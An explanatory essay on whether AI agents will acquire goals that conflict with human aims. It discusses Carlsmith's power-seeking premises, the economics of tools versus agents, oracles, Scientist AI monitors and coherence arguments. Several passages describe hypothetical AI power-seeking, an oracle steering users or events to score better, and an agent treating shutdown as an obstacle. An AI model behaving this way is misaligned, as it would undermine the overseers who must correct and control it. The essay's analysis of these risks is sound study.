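# Will AI systems become agentic and human-like, and would their goals conflict with ours?

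## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines able to perceive, learn, reason and act. Its most widely used products are language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and then produce text. More than a billion people converse with such systems every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Developers increasingly equip these models to take actions as well as answer questions, such as searching the web, writing and running software, or buying things. This has revived an older worry that people could come to share the world with artificial agents whose aims conflict with human aims.

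One form of the worry has seven premises:

1. AI systems become agents: they choose and carry out a series of actions towards an outcome without a person approving each one.
2. They are human-like: they resemble people in behaviour, concepts and apparent motives, whatever the machinery inside.
3. They are cheap enough to exist in great numbers.
4. They match or exceed people in intelligence.
5. They have wants or needs.
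6. Some of those wants or needs conflict with people's.
7. The conflict matters even without a sudden takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Conflict requires an AI system to want or need something, since otherwise it would have nothing to compete with people over. It also requires agency, because a program that only answers questions can mislead people but affects the world only through what they do with its answers. The argument fails if the system lacks agency, has no wants or needs, or has none that conflict with ours.

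The argument that AI systems' goals would conflict with ours doesn't require those systems to be human-like. An alien agent could compete with people for electricity or land just as a human-like one could. Human-likeness might even reduce the danger, because an agent that absorbed human morality along with human language would have some reason to leave people alone. The premise that AI systems will be human-like is a basis for guessing what they would want.

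The argument doesn't require AI agents to be cheap either, because an expensive agent could do great harm if it were capable enough. Low cost matters mainly because large numbers of agents can make up for limited ability. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat numbers ("supernumerosity") as a route to power separate from exceptional ability. They add that people may also hand control to systems that do useful work. The argument therefore requires AI systems to have influence, but superior intelligence is only one possible source of it.

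### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, software shows the network passages that people wrote and has it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In mathematical terms, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This value is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

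Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice, whether a legal brief or a villain's monologue, but has no assigned task.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from people comparing answers, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Some researchers describe post-training as selecting one persona, a character with traits and aims, from the many that the base model can simulate.

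Nobody has to write a goal into the model. In reinforcement learning, as Bales and colleagues explain, the system learns how to do a task through repeated trial and feedback, without the designer specifying the method. The score is part of the training setup. Nobody can tell from the training code alone whether the finished system has goals, or whether those goals match what the score rewarded.

On its own, the trained model only outputs text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software known as scaffolding. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow and fix it. The scaffolding passes the request to the model along with a list of tools, such as a browser and a command line. The model outputs a command, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model takes in the longer text and outputs the next command. This loop repeats until the model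 outputs a message that the work is finished or the software reaches a limit. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the scaffolding usually also provides a memory, often just files where the model can save notes for later steps.

Tool AI, by contrast, answers or advises and leaves every action to a person. The same model can serve in either role, and many products fall in between, with a person approving some steps and letting the system take others without review. Agents are also working for longer before they fail. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held, a tenfold increase would take between one and two years.

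### Wants, needs, misalignment and takeoff

A want is a stable disposition to choose or pursue one thing over another, and it need not involve feeling. A need is something a system must have to keep working or, if it can fare well or badly, to fare well. Every AI system needs electricity and hardware. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether any AI system can fare well or badly, but the argument does not depend on the answer. Bales and colleagues point out that the standard case for dangerous AI does not assume that AI systems are conscious, are persons, or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

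*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with a system that manages a company's supply chain. Gathering resources and keeping its options open would help it run the supply chain well, even if it did not crave power. The general claim that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, though usage varies. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares definitions that place the fault in a system's goals, in the behaviour that stems from them, or in a mismatch with the values its designers intended. Misalignment can be trivial, as in Thorstad's example of a system that values people's drinking green tea slightly too highly, which nobody would need to do anything about. A serious conflict requires a large difference,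 or a difference over something people cannot do without. Conflict can also arise without misalignment, since a system that does exactly what one company or army intends may work against everyone else.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A sudden takeoff would be over before society could respond, while a gradual one would last years or decades, so companies, courts and governments would face weak versions of a problem before strong ones. This would give them chances to correct mistakes, though they might not take them.

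### Where the argument comes from

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the argument's best-known predecessor the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he wrote that if AI systems surpass people at the tasks by which people control the world, and do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The argument has four steps: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves; it will consist of autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; those goals will by default be misaligned; and the agents will gain control of humanity's future.

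Ngo was most confident in the step about intelligence and least confident in the step about large-scale goals. He conceded that his reasoning about goals might rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that lack them. But he doubted anyone could avoid it entirely. Humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, so a forecast of what intelligent machines will do has to include some account of what motivates them.

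The comparison between species is the weakest part of the argument. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about the future of AI, lists several objections in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not come to dominate them. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them. Human dominance may also owe more to culture accumulated over generations than to individual intelligence. These objections weaken the inference from intelligence to control, but they leave open whether agents with conflicting aims would be a problem for some other reason.

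AI Impacts drops the analogy in another formulation, *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. It argues that if people build superhuman AI and take no special precautions, some of it will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it systematically steers towards some outcomes over others. On this argument, the outcomes it favours will probably be terrible for people, and it will probably achieve them, either by seizing power rapidly or by slowly accumulating resources. The same page also gives a good reason to be careful when talking about goals. Horses have goals of a sort but are useful partly because they do not pursue them with unlimited zeal, and commercially valuable AI might be similar.

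*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most explicit version of the argument. It concerns systems with three features: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they model the effects of gaining power accurately enough to take them into account when planning. Carlsmith did not consider a sudden takeoff essential to the argument, but he thought rapid progress would raise the risk because it leaves less time to learn from failures and turns a short lead into a large advantage.

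### How a chain of premises multiplies out

Carlsmith attached a probability to each of six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each number after the first is conditional: it is the chance that the premise holds if all the earlier ones do. The probability that all six hold is then the product

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise.

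| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them exist | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
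| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, the ruin of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Every probability in Carlsmith's column is at least 40%, but their product is about 5%. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives a much lower number even when each one is high. For example, six premises at 90% each give 53%.

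Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead. Forecasters may fail to assume the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, and they may avoid numbers near 100%, so every added premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound. When the superforecasters were asked directly for the probability of the whole chain, they gave 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Carlsmith found that the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for his own premises, and he asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers.

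Carlsmith made these forecasts in 2021 and raised his total to over 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, he left for the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, this time with no end date. Much of what he predicted in the first two rows describes products on sale in 2026. Setting both rows to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged roughly doubles his original total, to 10%.

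The seven-premise argument concludes that there would be a serious conflict, well short of the ruin of humanity, so the fourth row is more relevant to it than the last. In that row, for a trillion dollars of damage, the two estimates are close, at 14% and 10%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether such damage would grow into a total loss of human control, and whether that loss would ruin the future.

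### Autonomy, human-likeness and wants

Acting autonomously, behaving like a person and having wants of one's own are separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Autonomy comes largely from scaffolding, the software built around a model. Auto-GPT, an early agent that Bales and colleagues mention, connected ChatGPT to the internet and various other functions. This scaffolding greatly widened what the model could do but did not change its weights, or whatever stable dispositions it had or lacked.

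Human-like behaviour has a different origin, in pre-training on human text, and it can appear without any autonomy. A companion chatbot may produce jokes, sulks and endearments without ever taking an action in the world. A chess program, by contrast, steers towards checkmate despite an opponent's resistance but is not human-like. Having strange motives also does not determine whether a system is dangerous. Carlsmith, in an essay on *Joe Carlsmith Audio* (2025), argues that AI systems with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

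Evidence that an AI system wants something has to come from choices that stay stable when the wording, the task and the instructions change, and preferably from choices that require the system to give something up. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from choices whose consequences the chooser faces. An agent that works all night on a software fault has acted autonomously, but its user set the goal. A chatbot that outputs a plea not to be switched off has reproduced the way people write about death. Neither example shows whether the system would give anything up to keep running.

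## Why AI tools are being turned into agents

If an AI system that only gives advice is safer than one that acts, people could build advisers instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. The software isn't maximising anything that it could increase by tricking the driver.

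Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the calculation to a person, including the action's likely effects and the next-best options, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can choose to build either one, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to consist of tools by default. He thought such tools would be extremely useful, even for research on making AI safe, and that describing them as wanting anything would be a category error.

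Language-model agents still have this separation. The scaffolding runs the model's commands, so a developer can make it wait for a person's approval first. A developer can remove the wait just as easily, and in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will. The "want" in the title refers figuratively to pressure on the people who build and buy AI. Branwen says agents are worth more because they act without waiting, and become more capable because they can choose what to learn from and how.

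### What waiting for approval costs

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the AI needs one minute for each. Left alone, it finishes in 100 minutes. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, the task takes 1,100 minutes, or more than 18 hours, and the AI spends 91% of that time waiting. In general, the total time is

*n* × *a* + *k* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of steps, *a* is the AI's time per step, *k* is the number of steps that need approval, and *h* is the time each approval takes. A faster AI shrinks only the first part of the sum.

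| Steps needing approval | Total time if the AI takes one minute a step | Total time if the AI takes six seconds a step | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| 5 | 150 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All 100 | 1,100 minutes | 1,010 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

Making the AI ten times faster cuts the unsupervised task from 100 minutes to 10, but cuts the fully supervised task by only 8%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part takes up more of the total time. Branwen applies the law to high-speed share trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a rival without an overseer will win the trades.

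If only five steps require approval, the task takes 150 minutes, and people keep 95% of the time that full autonomy would save. A supervisor could handle nine such tasks in an eight-hour day, whereas approving every step of a single task would take more than two working days. The system with five approvals counts as an agent because it carries out the other 95 steps on its own. Economic pressure therefore favours agents over tools, but it gives people much less reason to remove the last five approvals than the first 95.

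Choosing in advance which five steps should need approval is difficult. For an agent fixing a slow website, they might include deleting data, spending money and changing the live site. A series of small edits could still weaken the site's security, even if no single edit seemed important enough to need approval.

The times in the table don't account for the errors that approval can prevent. If the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps right only about 37% of the time. A reviewer who caught and corrected nine errors in ten would raise that to about 90%. But if errors are harmless and easy to spot at the end, the unsupervised agent can start again. It would need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 minutes, which is only a quarter of the time full supervision takes. Approving every step makes economic sense mainly when errors are irreversible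 or hard to detect.

Reviewers also become less useful as AI improves. Branwen's example is advanced chess, where people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rely on a good adviser also lose the skill to notice when it is wrong, as some drivers do with satellite navigation. This weakens the safety case for tools, because a person who approves everything adds delay but not much protection.

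Branwen adds that buyers want results more than advice, just as a traveller who asks for directions wants to arrive. Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### How acting can make a system more capable

Branwen's second argument is that freedom to act makes a system better even at answering questions. For example, a conventional medical trial has a number of patients fixed in advance, but in a sequential trial researchers check the results as they arrive and can stop once the answer is clear, often with a fraction of the patients. Machine learning has similar methods. In active learning, the software chooses which examples to have labeled, based on how much it would learn from them. Other systems choose how long to compute, search for better settings for their own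 training, or look things up in an outside database.

Branwen also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also covers only performance, not safety. An agent that can do everything a tool does and also delete a company's records is at least as capable as the tool, but more dangerous.

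Much of Branwen's evidence concerns choices made within a model's computation. One example is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention greatly improved language models, but a model that uses it only to answer questions is still a tool. This evidence supports letting software control its own calculations, but letting it spend money or send emails without approval is a much bigger step.

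The argument is stronger for tasks such as programming, where acting provides information. Software that can run its code, read the error messages and try again will find faults that it would miss if it wrote the whole program in one go. It could do this in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm, with a person approving only what leaves it. But training is already pushing models towards action. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a news report on tests by the non-profit organisation METR, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A developer who trains a model this way to give better advice about code may also be training it to write and run code by itself.

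### When the best plan is to use an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even a pure planning tool would lead its users towards agents. He imagined a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal using only the resources its owner controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever, fast and already available. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

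The plan wouldn't have to mention agents. It could involve copying the tool's software into another system that acts, or arranging things so that people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong sometimes describes the tool as "motivated" to bring this about, but the argument requires only a program that ranks plans by how well they work and a list of resources that includes the program itself.

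Commenters on the essay raised two objections. One was that a tool can't include itself in a plan without some model of itself and of how it could be changed. The other was that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would do just that, much as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does next but not what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he had described a toy case, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

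Developers could weaken the effect by excluding the AI from the resources its plans may use, but many users would want it included. If a manager asks for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 customer emails, letting the software answer them is sensible advice. People still have to accept that advice, so Armstrong's argument mostly adds to Branwen's, because people already have commercial reasons to use agents and a competent adviser would point those reasons out. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool gradually more agentic when each small change seemed like a good idea. Such gradual change is closer to what has happened since than a tool scheming for its own release.

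### Services, oracles and other alternatives

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, set out the most developed alternative to agentic AI in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model, advanced AI is a collection of services, each of which does a limited job with limited time and resources, then stops. A company developing a drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules, a third to predict side effects and a fourth to criticise the results. Other services would help build new ones. Together, the services could outperform people at everything, including AI research, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal.

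In Drexler's model, as in much of today's AI industry, specialised systems do narrow jobs. These systems remain tools while a person reads each result and decides what to do with it. If software instead passes results from one system to the next until it reaches an outcome, the whole arrangement is an agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises this possibility and notes that a system can have agent properties even when every component is a specialised tool. Some work is also hard to divide among specialised systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

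An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Its owners can seal it off from the internet and check its answers. Checking is easy for some problems. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check the answer is simple. Other questions are less safe to ask. In their 2026 paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that an oracle whose answers people read is an agent that acts through text. An oracle trained to predict accurately could score better by making the world more predictable, or by getting users to ask easier questions. A forecast can also change what happens, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

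Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove this incentive. The owners hide a random sample of the oracle's answers from everyone, wait to see what happens, and use only the hidden answers in training. An answer that nobody reads can't influence events, so training never rewards the oracle for influencing them.

An oracle competing with agents is usually in the position of the bottom row of the table, because a person has to carry out every step. But by Amdahl's law, the human delay matters little when the rest of the work is slow. If a drug trial takes three years, an agent that skipped a week of human deliberation would save less than 1% of the total time. Oracles should therefore do best in slow physical work and worst in software, finance and online services, where AI agents have spread fastest.

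The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another kind of non-agentic system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. In simplified form,

P(answer given data) = sum over theories of P(answer given theory) × P(theory given data).

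If three theories fit the data but give different answers, the system's output reflects the disagreement instead of confidently adopting the theory that would please the user. Its developers would train it to explain the world, without rewarding it for changing the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency might still emerge unexpectedly and discuss ways to prevent it.

Scientist AI could also be used to check the actions of agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block it if that probability was too high. If each check took one second, checking all 100 steps of the earlier task would add less than two minutes. This would avoid the delay of waiting for people, which is the main disadvantage of the other alternatives. But it would still involve agents, and the protection would depend on how well Scientist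 AI could predict harm.

Myopic systems act but consider only immediate results. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time, multiplying a reward *t* steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can collect 1 point now, or spend this step gathering resources and collect 10 points on the next. The later reward is worth 10γ now, so the agent gathers resources whenever γ is above 0.1. A fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, takes the 1 point. Genewein and colleagues think myopic systems might avoid seeking resources or self-preservation, at least to some degree.

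Most valuable projects need steps whose benefits come only later. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a partial solution, in which an overseer scores each step during training by how promising it looks for the long term. The finished system can then work without waiting for approval. But it may miss good strategies that the overseer didn't recognise, so a competitor who trains only on final results could still build a more capable one.

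Genewein and colleagues conclude that superhuman ability may not require agency, but that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They also describe selection among companies and states, in which those that adopt technologies that increase productivity or power tend to expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence. These are judgements about incentives, and they don't estimate how large the advantage is. Laws or a serious accident could change the incentives, and Genewein and colleagues think either could slow AI development. A country that passed such laws alone would still risk the work moving elsewhere.

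### How much agents do on their own in late 2026

The best-known measure of agents' abilities is METR's time horizon. METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form,

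P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*: when *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR had published its result for o3 ten months earlier, so the horizon doubled about every four months in that period. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

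The name "time horizon" is misleading because it refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. METR also cautions that the figure doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

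The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, and every variation tried changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

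METR released new measurements in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

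METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they come with full instructions and software can usually check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates the share of its own researchers' tasks that its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

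Success depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The rise understates that improvement if researchers started assigning harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to pick tasks that suited the agents.

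These results are far below what METR's horizons would suggest, since an agent with a 12-hour horizon should usually succeed on a three-hour task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, METR horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over from an employee. It doesn't show that agents are rarely useful, because an agent that often fails can still be worth using.

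If a task would take a researcher three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it saves an average of 83 minutes (0.46 × 180), before counting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. Delegation saves time overall if the instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes in total, or less than 45 minutes at a 25% success rate. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is much more likely for draft code than for a change to a system that customers are using.

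OpenAI's researchers evidently find it worthwhile to delegate work to agents. In September, its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). In a survey the company published in November, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The answers were hypothetical, but they indicate how much a laboratory would expect to lose by going back to tools. On the day OpenAI published the September figure, its chief scientist argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

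People still decide what these agents work on. OpenAI described its system as an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and its human researchers continued to set the priorities. Agents in the sense of autonomous workers exist, and competition gives companies strong reasons to build more of them. But completion rates don't show whether these agents have goals of their own, because an agent that pursues a user's aim through a hundred steps and then drops it could score as well as one whose aims persist from one task to the next.

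## Whether capable agents must have goals of their own

An agent assigned to fix a slow website has that goal for as long as the job lasts. A standing goal would persist into later tasks, whoever sets them. This matters because a user can replace a temporary goal by typing a new instruction, but a standing goal might survive the change. Some researchers have argued that highly capable agents will tend to acquire standing goals even if nobody intends it. One of their arguments comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, and another from the nature of long tasks.

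### Money pumps and consistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. If the agent starts with A, a trader can offer it C in place of A, then B in place of C, then A in place of B. The agent accepts all three swaps and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An agent that ranked A first, B second and C third would have refused the first swap.

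A ranking is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but most real actions are gambles. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, for rational choice between gambles. In one common version there are four:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences never run in a cycle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
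- If it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other percentage.

An agent that meets these conditions behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome).

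Suppose an agent's utilities are 100 for a car, 60 for a bicycle and 0 for nothing. It would not trade the bicycle for a 50% chance of the car, which is worth 50 to it, but it would for a 70% chance, which is worth 70. The axioms therefore add a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another, but they don't limit which things it prefers.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that an agent that loses things it values because its preferences are inconsistent will fix the inconsistency only if it can detect the problem, stands to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, treats the loss as a reason to change, and is able to change its preferences. Advanced AI therefore might not turn itself into a consistent maximiser. Today's language models mostly fail the last condition,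 because their weights stay fixed while they work. But developers can push them towards consistency during training, because reinforcement learning that scores final results gives low scores to a system that uses up resources only to end up where it started.

Grace expected greater consistency to make an agent more goal-directed in most cases, because inconsistency wastes effort. For example, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities will make little progress on any of them. Grace concluded that there is some pressure towards goal-directedness, but that its strength is unknown and it may often be too weak to matter.

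An agent's attempts to fix its inconsistent preferences could also fail. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), Grace describes a hypothetical agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a cycle, so a trader can still exploit it.

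### Why any behaviour can count as maximising something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a more basic objection, which is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that just twitches. For any history *h* and action *a*, define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, so it maximises U even though it isn't trying to bring about any outcome. It would also be hard to exploit, because it has no evident preferences that a trader could use against it. Shah concluded that the theorems alone give no reason to expect a superintelligent system to have goals in the ordinary sense.

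*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that everything maximises something but proposes a more practical test. A system's behaviour will look goal-directed if treating the system as a maximiser is a good way to understand it. The twitching robot fails because nobody could write down its utility function without already knowing every twitch. Treating a chess program as a maximiser is useful, because someone who knows it plays to win can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves.

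Grace and Shah agreed on most of this. In a discussion of Grace's essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), they distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Both thought that pressure for consistency could move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

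Richard Ngo, who named the "second species" argument, thought that even this discussion was too confident. He argued that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent, with its instincts, concepts and habits, to maximise utility. He compared utility to health points in video games, where characters die when their health points reach zero. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor wouldn't know how to start building an artificial liver with as many health points as possible.

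Applying money pumps to standing goals raises a further problem. Suppose a coding agent adds a feature to a website on Monday for one user and removes it on Tuesday for another. It has used computing power to end up where it started, like the agent that traded its way back to A. But both users got what they asked for. The work was a waste from the agent's point of view only if it already had a preference about the feature that covered both days. Pressure for consistency could make such a preference more orderly but couldn't create it.

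### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made a different argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that being able to complete long tasks and having wants are more or less the same thing. In his purely behavioural sense of the word, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, as a chess program does with checkmate. His reasoning was that long projects keep going wrong in unexpected ways, and a system that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish one.

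A system can't avoid this by planning everything in advance. A research project with ten experiments, each with three possible results, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of results, and real projects have far more. Something has to keep working out the next step as the results come in.

Soares also argued that the target might not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they invented birth control. A system that had become good at removing obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

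Critics accepted that something has to keep steering a long project but denied that it has to be the model. If a language model can work out which action would best achieve X because it is good at predicting consequences, it could do the same for Y. The scaffolding can prompt the model again after every setback. The goal is then a line of text that the user can rewrite, and the model itself needn't want X. A model trained on an overseer's ratings of each step, as in Farquhar's method, might come to want good ratings but would have much less reason to want the project's final outcome.

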